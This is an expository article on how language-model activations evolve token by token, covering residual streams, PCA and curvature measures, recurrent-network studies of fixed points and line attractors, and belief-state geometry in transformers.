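# How a language model's internal activations change token by token, and what the resulting trajectories show

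## What is recorded at each token and how it becomes a trajectory

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of the model produces a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation or hidden state. Researchers save the vectors that one layer produces for successive tokens. Each vector is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the path through these points in order is an activation trajectory. Because nobody can look at a space of that size directly, researchers reduce the path to two or three dimensions, most often with principal component analysis (PCA), or compute a few numbers that describe its shape.

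Interest in these paths has grown as models have begun to write thousands of tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers disagree about what the paths show. Some think they show the model's computation, including parts that never appear in the text. Others think the text is at least as good a guide and much easier to study. Still others think that many of the striking shapes come from the method and would appear in data with no interesting computation behind them. Much of this disagreement depends on what the recorded vectors are and how one relates to the next.

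### One step of generation

The models in question are transformers, which first split the text into tokens and look up a stored vector for each, called the token embedding. They must also represent the order of the tokens. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, adds a learned vector for each position, while Meta's LLaMA rotates certain vectors inside its layers by an amount that depends on position (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025, *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*). The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer consists of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each token's vector on its own.

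Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. The paper also points out that the stream's axes are arbitrary, because rotating the whole space and the model's weight matrices to match would leave the output unchanged. The architecture therefore gives no special meaning to any particular number in the vector, so it makes sense to work with distances, angles and principal components, which do not depend on the choice of axes.

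An attention layer computes three further vectors from each token's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To process token t, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including t. The softmax function turns these products into positive weights that sum to one. The layer then takes the weighted sum of the values and uses a final matrix to map the result into token t's residual stream. Many attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them and reuses them at every later step.

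After the last layer, the model multiplies the newest token's vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for each item in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Only the last token's vector enters this multiplication (Sarfati, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*), although earlier tokens have already influenced it through attention. The software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random from the distribution. It adds the new token to the text and repeats the cycle.

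In a transformer, the activation of token t at layer 20 depends on the layer-19 vectors of token t and of every token before it. It does not take the layer-20 activation of token t−1 as an input. That activation supplies a key and a value to layer 21, so it affects token t only from layer 21 upwards. The states in a layer-20 trajectory therefore do not directly produce one another. One state can affect the next only by passing through the remaining layers and influencing the choice of the next token, which the model then takes as input.

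*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) treats the language model as a dynamical system and defines its state as the hidden states of all the tokens in the context window. The paper then analyses the path of the newest token's vector, which is only part of that state. Two texts can pass through nearly the same point at one layer and separate at the next token because their earlier tokens differ.

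### Across tokens and across layers

The word "trajectory" has two meanings in this literature. Jaca and colleagues call a path horizontal if it follows the newest token from one generation step to the next at a fixed layer, and vertical if it follows a single token up through the layers. The dispute over chains of thought mostly concerns horizontal paths, but many well-known pictures show vertical ones. Sarfati and colleagues cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens, ran them through a 24-layer GPT-2 model and followed the last token of each chunk through the layers. The paths clustered tightly around a common average. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) also traced vertical paths, using Llama 3.1 8B and recording twice in each of its 32 layers, so each path has 64 points.

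On a vertical path, the step from one layer to the next is exactly what the intervening attention and MLP added to the residual stream. On a horizontal path, the step from one token to the next is the difference between two sums that the model built up separately, each from its own token embedding. No component of the model computes that difference. The architecture sets the number of points on a vertical path, while a horizontal path is as long as the output, which may be forty tokens or thirty thousand.

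Even specialists can confuse trajectories across tokens with trajectories across layers. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) carefully separates the two, but it lists *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories* (Hosseini and Fedorenko, 2023) among the studies that follow single tokens across layers. Hosseini and Fedorenko's formula takes the difference between adjacent tokens within one layer, and they compare the results across layers only afterwards.

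*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measures change across tokens and change across layers separately in a reasoning model. Change across tokens distinguished correct from incorrect solutions over a broad range of layers, while change across layers did so only at a few depths.

### Recording the activations

Researchers need access to a model's weights to record its activations, so nearly all of this work uses open-weight models. The usual procedure has two passes. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, spells it out for two Llama models:

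1. Give the model a prompt of P tokens and let it generate T more.
2. Join prompt and output into one text of P + T tokens and run the model over all of it once. The text is now fixed, and the model chooses nothing.
3. Save the vectors of the chosen layer, one per token.
4. Keep the vector of the last prompt token as the starting state, followed by the vectors of the T generated tokens. The trajectory has T + 1 points.

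The second pass reproduces the activations of the first, apart from small rounding differences, because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it.

Counting from zero, the starting state in step 4 is at position P−1. Suppose the prompt is "The cat sat on", with its four tokens at positions 0 to 3, and the model continues with "the mat". The software picked "the" using probabilities computed from the vector at position 3, where the input token is "on". The vector at position 4 has "the" as its input and predicts "mat". In general, the vector at position t−1 predicts token t. A researcher who wants to know whether the activations hold an answer before it appears at position t must therefore stop at t−1, because the input at position t already includes the answer.

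The alternative is to save activations while the model generates. Gjølbye and colleagues did this for 11 models on 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic. Saving slowed generation so much that the runs took weeks to months, and the archive came to about 3 terabytes even though they kept only five layers and every tenth token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is about a quarter of a megabyte per token, so saving every layer at every token of a 10,000-token reasoning text would take about 2.6 gigabytes.

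"The activation at a layer" is slightly ambiguous. Ning and colleagues list six points in each layer where activations can be recorded: after each of two normalisation steps, at the outputs of the attention and the MLP, and in the residual stream after each of those outputs is added to it. Gjølbye and colleagues record the residual stream at the end of the layer, which is a common choice.

Researchers must also decide where the trajectory begins and ends. Reasoning models often mark off their chain of thought with special delimiters. For ordinary chat models, which lack these delimiters, Gjølbye and colleagues had to infer the boundary from signs such as the first block of code. They consider this difference a limitation of their comparison.

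### Principal component analysis

The rows of a matrix X hold n activations of d numbers each. PCA first subtracts the average row from every row to centre the points at the origin. The first principal component is the direction along which the centred points vary most. It is the unit vector v that maximises the sum of squared projections, Σ(xᵢ·v)², where xᵢ is the i-th centred row. Each later component maximises the same sum among directions perpendicular to all earlier components.

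In practice, software finds all the principal components at once through a singular value decomposition of the centred matrix, X = UΣVᵀ, as Fernando and Guitchounts describe. The columns of V are the components. If σₖ is the k-th singular value, component k explains a share σₖ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) of the total variance. Multiplying the centred data by the first two columns of V gives the coordinates for a two-dimensional plot.

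When each activation has only two numbers, the components can be computed by hand. Suppose four successive states are (−3, −1), (−1, −3), (1, 3) and (3, 1). Their average is (0, 0), so centring changes nothing. The squares of each coordinate sum to 20, and the products of the two coordinates sum to 12. The matrix with rows (20, 12) and (12, 20) has eigenvalues 32 and 8, which are the squared singular values. The first component is (1, 1)/√2 and explains 32/40, or 80%, of the variance. The second is (1, −1)/√2 and explains the remaining 20%.

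| State | Activation | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−3, −1) | −2.83 | −1.41 |
| 2 | (−1, −3) | −2.83 | 1.41 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 2.83 | −1.41 |
| 4 | (3, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 |

States 1 and 2 share one value on the first component, and states 3 and 4 share another. A plot of that component alone would show a single jump, from state 2 to state 3. It would miss the first and third moves, which run entirely along the second component, even though the first component accounts for 80% of the variance.

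The directions with the most variance also don't necessarily have the most effect on the model's predictions. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on their paths across layers by keeping only the leading directions after each layer and comparing the resulting predictions with the original ones. The predictions stayed close to the original down to about 256 of the 1,024 dimensions, so a plot with two axes leaves out most of what they depended on.

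Ning and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and LLaMA, the first token of a text has a much longer activation vector than the rest. A few such outliers can dominate the components and leave the other points bunched together in the plot. One remedy is to scale all activations to the same length before the analysis, which discards any information in the lengths. Ning and colleagues also skip the centring step to keep the origin in place, so their components differ slightly from those defined above.

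The components don't depend on the order of the states, so shuffling the four states leaves them unchanged. The researcher adds the line that joins the dots in a plot. A smooth curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because PCA also produces smooth curves from random walks.

t-SNE and UMAP are two other common ways to make a flat map. PCA is linear: every axis is a fixed direction in the original space, and a researcher can apply the same axes to new data. t-SNE converts the distances between points into probabilities of being neighbours, then arranges the points on the page so that the neighbourhoods match as well as possible. UMAP builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours and looks for a layout that preserves the graph. Both can bring out clusters that PCA blurs. Ning and colleagues prefer UMAP of the two because it keeps more of the large-scale arrangement. But the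 axes of either map have no meaning of their own, the result depends on settings such as the number of neighbours, and the map stretches some regions and shrinks others. A long jump on a UMAP plot may be a short one in the model, so it is unsafe to measure the length or curvature of a trajectory there.

### Measuring the shape

Measures computed from the full vectors avoid the loss of information in a plot. Gjølbye and colleagues use three related measures. Path length is the sum of the distances between successive states. Displacement is the straight-line distance from the first state to the last. Directness is displacement divided by path length, and it ranges from 0 for a path that returns to its start to 1 for a straight line.

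In the worked example, the three moves are (2, −2), (2, 6) and (2, −2), with lengths of 2.83, 6.32 and 2.83, so the path length is 11.98. The first and last states differ by (6, 2), so the displacement is 6.32 and the directness is 0.53. Directness usually falls as a path gets longer, whatever the model is doing, so it is risky to compare the directness of a short answer with that of a long one.

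Curvature describes how sharply the path turns. Hosseini and Fedorenko adopted a definition from research on vision. With vₖ for the step from state k to state k+1, the curvature there is the angle between successive steps:

cₖ = arccos( vₖ₊₁·vₖ / (‖vₖ₊₁‖ ‖vₖ‖) )

The angle at each turn is averaged over the sentence. An angle of 0 degrees means the path continues straight, and 180 degrees means it reverses direction. In the example, both turns have a cosine of −8/17.9 = −0.45, an angle of about 117 degrees.

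Even a path through unrelated points turns back on itself at every step. If three points are drawn independently from the same high-dimensional cloud, the middle point is the end of the first step and the start of the second, so it enters the two steps with opposite signs. This makes the cosine between the steps about −0.5 and the angle about 120 degrees.

The average cosine between successive steps, which Anderson calls "coherence", would be −0.5 for unrelated points, even if attention and feed-forward layers did not work against each other. A negative value alone is therefore poor evidence of such opposition. One of Anderson's main findings is a coherence of about −0.4 for law, science, mathematics and code, in models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which he interprets as a universal signature of this opposition.

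Other papers use the word "curvature" for different quantities. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), a study of multi-turn conversations, uses it for the cosine, so a high "curvature" there means a straight path. Gjølbye and colleagues use Menger curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the circle through three consecutive points. They report its standard deviation along the path, which measures how uneven the bending is. The four example states all lie on a circle of radius √10, so their Menger curvature is 0.32 at both turns and its standard deviation is zero, even though both turns are sharp. Doubling every activation would halve the Menger curvature but leave the angle at each turn unchanged.

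### What the choice of layer and tokens changes

The same text gives differently shaped paths at different layers. Hosseini and Fedorenko ran 8,408 English sentences through the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Average curvature fell substantially from the early layers to the middle ones, and for some sentences it rose again towards the end. An untrained copy of the model showed no systematic change, so the straightening comes from training, not the architecture alone. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) places the minimum curvature in GPT-2 XL at about layer 23 and reports early-layer curvature close to the chance level. It also reports that curvature correlates most strongly with the model's uncertainty about the next token around the layers where paths are straightest, but the correlation peaks at only about 0.15.

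The pattern also appears in Gemma-2-27B, a larger and newer model. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) finds that the model's paths are straightest at layers 15 to 25 and that they straighten less for random text. Both this study and Hosseini and Fedorenko suggest that paths bend late because the final layers must turn the representation back into a choice among words. This is plausible, but both offer it only as a conjecture.

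Studies still differ in which layers they record. Anderson records only the final layer, where, on this evidence, paths have begun to bend again. *Geometry of Divergence* uses one intermediate layer per model, such as layer 22 in Qwen3-14B and layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B. Gjølbye and colleagues report the median over five layers from bottom to top. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different trajectory shapes without contradicting each other.

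The choice of which tokens to keep matters just as much. A path through every token includes a lot of local grammar. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) highlights words such as "and" and "that", which are easy to predict but start a new phrase, so the path changes direction. Some researchers prefer to keep one vector per sentence, usually at its last token, reasoning that attention has by then gathered information from the earlier tokens.

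Activations change unusually around the end of a sentence, however. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, ran English stories through the model Qwen3-4B and aligned the activations at sentence ends. The path turned more sharply just before the end, was straightest at the final word, and took its largest step from there into the next sentence. Measures of processing load, such as the number of grammatical links still open, did not fully account for the change in curvature. The evidence comes from one model and written narratives. If the pattern holds more widely, a trajectory built from sentence ends contains only states from this unusual point in each sentence, and each of its steps includes one of the large jumps between sentences.

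*Geometry of Divergence* samples more coarsely, keeping one vector per turn of a conversation, at the last token of the user's message. Dropping any states changes the measures. Keeping only the first and last of the four example states, for instance, would raise directness from 0.53 to 1.

Averaging has an even stronger effect. Replacing the example states with the averages of neighbouring pairs gives the path (−2, −2), (0, 0), (2, 2). The original path turned by 117 degrees twice, but this one is a straight line, with directness 1 and curvature 0. Overlapping averages share most of their tokens, so neighbouring points end up close together no matter what the model did.

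Averaging over many texts at the same position cancels what is particular to each text and leaves what they have in common, mainly the effect of position. Ning and colleagues use it for this purpose. A smooth average curve may not match the trajectory of any single text.

### Probes, and the two kinds of embedding

A trajectory plot shows where the activations vary but doesn't target a particular property. To read a chosen property from activations, researchers train a probe, a small predictor that is usually linear. A linear probe computes w·h + b from the activation h, with the weights w and the constant b set by training. Gjølbye and colleagues, for example, train linear probes to predict a problem's difficulty from the activation of the last prompt token, and test them on problems not used in training. An attention probe also learns how to weight and combine the activations of many tokens.

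The direction a probe finds may have little to do with the leading principal components. Suppose that in the four-state example some property is absent in states 1 and 3 and present in states 2 and 4. The difference between the two coordinates is −2, 2, −2, 2, which predicts the property perfectly, although the first principal component does not reflect it at all. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not whether the model uses it.

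Activations are also easy to confuse with embeddings, partly because many people call the residual stream vectors "embeddings" too, as Elhage and colleagues note. A token embedding is the fixed vector that a model stores for each vocabulary item and feeds into the first layer. Words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings; *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* gives the example of "iguana" and "snake". The embedding of "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, but its activations differ because attention mixes in information from the surrounding words. *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models* uses both embeddings and activations from Llama-3.2-1B, taking vectors from the embedding layer and each of the 16 layers above it.

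A text embedding is a single vector that a separate model produces to represent the meaning of a whole piece of text. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (2023) describes how some of these models average the vectors of all the tokens. It also points out that models which generate text token by token form no such explicit vector for a sentence, because what they represent is spread over layers and attention heads. (The paper uses "trajectories" in another sense, for possible continuations of a text.) A text embedding depends only on the words, so a paragraph has the same embedding whichever model wrote it, whereas different models' activations are in different spaces.

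Both kinds of embedding can turn a finished output into a path. We can look up the token embeddings in text order, or run an embedding model on each sentence or on successively longer prefixes of the text, then connect the resulting vectors in order. PCA, directness and curvature apply to this path just as they do to activations, but the path contains only information from the text and the embedding model.

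## Trajectories as computation: the case from recurrent networks

The view that a trajectory shows the computation has its strongest support in recurrent neural networks, a common architecture for text before the transformer. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a single hidden vector h of fixed size. At each step it combines h with the vector x of the incoming token to produce the next hidden vector:

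h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

Training determines the function F, which is then the same at every step. The network has no access to earlier tokens, so whatever it retains of them must be in h. If two texts lead to the same h, the network will process every continuation of them identically. Each point on the trajectory is therefore the network's whole memory at that moment, and together with the next token it determines the next point. In a transformer, by contrast, the state at one token does not directly produce the next token's state at the same layer.

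### Elman's grammar network

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), Jeffrey Elman used PCA to study such trajectories. He trained a network with 70 hidden units to predict the next word in sentences like "boys who mary chases feed cats". After each word, the network copied its 70 hidden values into "context units", which fed back into the hidden layer along with the next word. An arbitrary code with a single active unit represented each of the 23 vocabulary items, so the code for "boy" did not mark it as a noun or as singular.

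In pilot runs, the network failed to learn when trained on the full range of sentences from the start. Elman therefore began with 10,000 simple sentences and raised the share of sentences with relative clauses in stages to 75%. On new sentences, the trained network's predictions were close to the true next-word probabilities, with an average cosine of 0.85. After "boys who mary chases", it predicted a verb that agreed with "boys" rather than "mary", and it did not predict a noun, although "chases" normally needs an object right after it.

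To see how the network did this, Elman froze its weights, ran the training sentences through it and applied PCA to the hidden vectors. He then plotted the paths of a few sentences that differed in one grammatical respect.

The second component reflected whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. The paths for "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys" differed slightly at the first word and merged after the verb, when the subject's number no longer mattered. The paths for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and its plural counterpart stayed apart through the relative clause and merged only at the main verb. Neither of these longer sentences was in the training data.

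Components 1 and 3 together separated types of verb. Elman compared "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy", whose verbs respectively forbid, allow and require an object. The trajectory went to a different place for each verb. Subject nouns also lay in a different region from object nouns.

Components 1 and 11 showed how deeply clauses were nested. Elman started from "boy chases boy" and added relative clauses, as in "boy chases boy who chases boy" and "boy who chases boy chases boy". The path for a relative clause had the same shape as the path for the main clause but was shifted to the left and slightly down, and its exact position depended on which noun the clause described. A second relative clause inside the first produced another shifted copy. After about three levels the copies lost precision. This did more harm when a clause came in the middle of a sentence than when each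 new clause followed the last, because the network then had to return to an earlier subject to predict the right verb.

Component 11 accounts for far less variance than the leading components, so a standard plot of the first two would not have shown this clause-depth pattern. Elman found it by looking through many components, and with 70 to choose from, some may separate a handful of sentences by chance. He reports that the pattern held for all sentences of the same grammatical form, which makes chance less likely, but he did not alter the hidden vectors to see whether the predictions changed. He also warned that PCA is linear, whereas the network's next layer may combine the components in nonlinear ways, so the plots may miss part of the computation.

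### Finite-state grammars

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, studied the same kind of network on a task where they knew in advance which states the network needed. A finite-state grammar is a set of nodes joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter, and a walk from the start node to the end node spells out a string. Knowing the current node is enough to predict the next letter.

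They trained a network with only three hidden units on 60,000 random strings from a grammar of this kind. The network accepted all of 20,000 grammatical test strings. Of another 130,000 strings, most of them random, it accepted the 260 that were grammatical and rejected the rest. Its hidden vectors formed clusters that corresponded to the nodes of the grammar, so its trajectory closely matched the walk through the grammar.

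Later work supports this interpretation. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports that when networks started in one of their clusters with random noise added, they still jumped between the right clusters as they processed further symbols. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) compares hidden vectors with the true states of known automata and finds that standard clustering methods recover those states in well-trained networks.

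Good performance did not require the match between clusters and nodes, though. A network with 15 hidden units learned the grammar just as well, but only two of the nodes had a single cluster each. The other clusters split according to the letter that had led to the node, even though that letter made no difference to the prediction. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues call the close match in the small network the exception. A larger network has room to keep traces of the past that its task doesn't require, and these traces also shape the trajectory.

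Small movements can also matter a great deal, so the distance between two states is a poor guide to how important their difference is. In a second grammar, the last letter of each string had to match the first, with an unrelated stretch of letters in between. The first letter only "shaded" the states in the middle, moving them slightly, but the network could use this shift to predict the last letter. It predicted correctly 75% of the time when the middle stretch had the same statistics after either first letter. When training used slightly different statistics for the two cases, accuracy on the original test rose to 100%.

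### A line of fixed points

Elman and Servan-Schreiber's group compared hidden vectors with a known grammar. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) analysed the update function F itself in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained four types of recurrent network to classify reviews from three collections as positive or negative. Their main example is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps, trained on Yelp reviews.

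They first applied PCA to the hidden vectors from 1,000 test reviews. Two or three components explained about 90% of the variance, whereas the hidden vectors of an untrained network spread over many more dimensions. When plotted, each review's path began near the centre. Words such as "amazing" moved it towards one end, words such as "horrible" moved it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it.

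These paths resembled a line attractor, a mechanism known from neuroscience. A fixed point is a state h* that the update leaves unchanged when there is no input, so F(h*, 0) = h*. A line attractor is a row of such points that nearby states return to. If the network has one, the state's position along the line can store a running total of the evidence, because that position stays the same until an informative word changes it.

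The authors derived four predictions from this hypothesis and tested each one.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed points form a line in the direction that the output layer reads | Search for fixed points numerically | About 500 approximate fixed points along one curve, in the expected direction |
| Without input, the state settles on the line and stays there | Start from random states that occur in real reviews and feed in nothing | Movement falls almost to zero within a few steps |
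| Positive and negative words push the state in opposite directions | Compute the push of each word near the fixed points | Opposite pushes, and almost none for neutral words |
| The network retains these pushes along the line | Compare the direction that fades most slowly with the direction of the line | Close agreement across the fixed points |

To find the fixed points, they started from many states the network had visited and adjusted h from each one to minimise ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²/N, where N is the number of hidden units. They kept the points where this quantity fell below 10⁻⁸.

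The third and fourth tests rely on linearisation. Very close to a fixed point, a linear rule approximates F well. With Δh for the displacement from the fixed point, the rule is:

Δh(t+1) ≈ J_rec Δh(t) + J_inp x(t)

The matrix J_rec describes how a small displacement carries over to the next step, and J_inp describes how a word pushes the state. An eigenvector of J_rec is a direction in which a displacement keeps its direction and is simply multiplied by a number λ, the eigenvalue, at each step. After k tokens, λᵏ of it is left. The memory time in that direction is

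τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

which is the number of tokens it takes a displacement to shrink to about 37% of its size. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a memory time of about 9.5 tokens, and 0.999 gives about 1,000.

In the LSTM, the slowest direction had a memory time of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100, while changes along most of the others faded much faster. The average Yelp review has about 175 words. By the end of such a review, about 84% of a change made by the first word remains along the slowest direction, compared with about 17% along a direction with a memory time of 100 tokens. Nearly everything the network retains from the opening is therefore in its position along the slowest direction.

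The linear rule also separates the effects of individual words. Each word changes the state by J_inp x, but only the part of that change in the slow direction lasts. This part was large for positive and negative words, with opposite signs, and close to zero for neutral ones. Because it hardly fades, the final position is roughly the sum of these parts, so the network is mostly counting positive and negative words.

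This result is much stronger than a plot alone because it includes a mechanism, identified from the update function, that explains why the paths looked as they did. The same mechanism appeared in nearly every combination of network and dataset, although one simple recurrent network also had an unstable oscillation.

The result has two limits. The linear rule was off by only about 10% after one step, but the errors built up over a whole review, and a fully linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original. The task is also easy for a method that looks for simple mechanisms. A "bag-of-words" model, which adds up one weight per word and ignores word order, reached 93.4% on Yelp against 95.1% for the LSTM, and on IMDB film reviews it beat all four recurrent networks.

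### Negation and emphasis

Counting words can't explain how a network handles "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that shuffling the words of each Yelp review lowered the accuracy of their best network, a GRU (another gated type), by about 4 percentage points, roughly to the level of a bag-of-words model. The network was evidently using word order.

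To find words that change how the network responds to the next word, they measured how much J_inp changed after the network read each of the 10,000 most common words. Words such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" caused large changes. These words pushed the state away from the line, and it returned over the next five to ten tokens. While the state was off the line, a word like "bad" had a weaker or reversed effect after "not" and a stronger effect after "extremely".

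Two dimensions captured 96% of these sideways movements. Negating words lay in one part of this plane and emphasising words in another. The plot of the two leading principal components did not show this, even though those components explained most of the variance. The plane was found only by measuring changes in the network's response to words.

To test whether the network needed these directions, they removed the sideways part of the state at every step. The network still added up positive and negative words but no longer responded to negation or emphasis, and its accuracy fell about as much as it did with shuffled words. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

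Another test examined the network's starting state, which was also learned in training and was unexpectedly far from the line in the plot. This state acted much like the word "extremely", giving extra weight to the first words of a review. Removing this effect reduced accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews in the test set, while removing random directions did not reduce it.

Finally, they used what they had learned to improve the bag-of-words model, adding temporary effects for modifying words and for the beginning and end of a review. This raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. Knowing the mechanism was therefore enough to build a simple model that performed nearly as well as the network.

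### Other tasks and other networks

With more than two categories, the fixed points no longer form a line. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, trained networks to sort texts into three topics and found that the fixed points filled a triangle, with one corner per topic. Three topics need only two dimensions because the choice depends on the differences in evidence between them. In general, N separate categories gave a shape with N − 1 dimensions. Star ratings, which have a natural order, gave a flat sheet.

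Aitken and colleagues could predict these shapes from a table of how often each word occurs in each category of the training data. This supports the idea that the networks accumulate evidence, but it means that the shapes reflect the statistics of the data as well as the network. The number of dimensions also changed with the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training.

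In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested how much such findings depend on the particular network. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three simple tasks. In one task, the network had to store three binary values, and its trajectories moved between the eight corners of a cube, each of which was a stable fixed point. The arrangement of fixed points and the routes between them was very similar in all types of network, but the detailed geometry of the hidden vectors varied much more. By one common measure, a trained network could resemble an untrained network of its own type more closely than a trained network of another type. Similar geometry is therefore weak evidence of a similar computation, and fixed points are a better basis for comparison.

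Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, studied networks that identify the purpose of a user's request. The activation paths ended in separate outer regions, one for each purpose, but the number and type of fixed points varied with the kind of network and its settings. Purposes that were rare in the training data had less distinct regions.

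### What carries over to transformers

A transformer's trajectory at one layer has no update function F, so researchers can't search it for fixed points in the same way. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) shows that a transformer can still count as a recurrent network if its state is a matrix that gains a row with every token.

Another obstacle is that information flows upward through the layers. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, point out that if a transformer updates a state step by step, each update must be in a higher layer than the last, until no layers are left. In their example, a man with a fishing pole drives to "the bank". The upper layers may interpret this as a river bank, but the lower layers can't access that result when they process later tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes then answered that this bank very likely had an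 ATM, although newer models make this mistake much less often. A model can get around the limit by writing its conclusion down, because the written tokens enter again at the bottom layer.

Sentiment allows a direct comparison between recurrent networks and transformers. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a single direction for positive and negative sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and could reverse many of the models' judgements by changing activations along it. Both results resemble the recurrent case. But the models also stored summaries of the sentiment at commas, full stops and certain nouns, which attention read later. Removing the sentiment direction everywhere eliminated 76% of the models' above-chance accuracy on film reviews, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%. A recurrent network must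 carry its running total in every state, but a transformer can store it at a comma and read it later, so a trajectory may seem to lose information that the model still has.

Fixed points do occur in "looped" language models, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly to each token. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca and colleagues note that an ordinary transformer has no single map to repeat, because each layer has its own weights. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that the states of Huginn, a looped model, tend to approach fixed points as the number of repetitions grows. This happens over depth, not from one token to the next, and some later tokens settle before earlier ones.

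The methods of the recurrent-network studies carry over to language models better than the mechanism those studies found. Researchers can still use a plot to make predictions, look for directions that matter even though activations vary little along them, and test what changes when those directions are removed, compared with removing random ones.

Mozer and colleagues explain that for some update rules, a single function can compute the current state directly from the whole input sequence, without computing the earlier states. A transformer that has learned such a function can pass through the same states as a recurrent network, even though it computes each state separately from the text.

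## Trajectories as changing beliefs: the case in transformers

A transformer computes each activation afresh from the text so far, but its trajectory can still follow a rule if every activation contains the same kind of summary of that text. This summary may be a belief state, which is a probability distribution over things the text does not state outright, such as the process that produced it. In the strongest version of this idea, good prediction requires such a distribution, and probability theory determines how each new token should change it, so researchers can work out in advance how a transformer's activations will move.

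### Two coins

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. Before the first toss, the probability that the coin is A is 0.5. After each toss, Bayes' rule multiplies each coin's probability by that coin's chance of giving the observed result, then rescales the products to sum to one. If the first toss lands heads, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for coin A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for coin B, so the probability of coin A rises to 0.40/0.50 = 0.80.

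| Tosses so far | Probability of coin A | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Heads, heads | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The belief moves along a line between 0 and 1, and it is at the same point after "heads, heads, tails" as after "heads", because a heads and a tails cancel out. If a model's activations encode this belief along some direction, they should have the same value in that direction after both texts, even though the texts differ in length and in their last word.

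Now suppose the person secretly swaps the coins with 10% probability after each toss. Recent tosses then count for more than old ones. The probability that the latest toss used coin A is 0.56 after heads-heads-tails, but 0.84 after tails-heads-heads. Without swaps, both sequences give 0.80. The process with swaps is a hidden Markov model (HMM), which moves at random among hidden states and emits a token with each move.

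For each token x, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ describes the process. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. If the row vector η is the current belief, the belief after token x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

For the coins without swaps, the matrix for heads has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives the same 0.80 as before. With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The belief-state geometry is the set of all points that some text can lead to, and it can be derived from the process without examining a network.

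A belief can contain more than the probabilities of the next token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" can conclude that the next digit is random, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and that the one after it is 0. A reader who sees "10" also considers 0 and 1 equally likely, but only because the process could be at either of two positions in the cycle, and the next digit will show which. A network that kept only its next-digit probabilities would lose this distinction and make worse predictions one step later.

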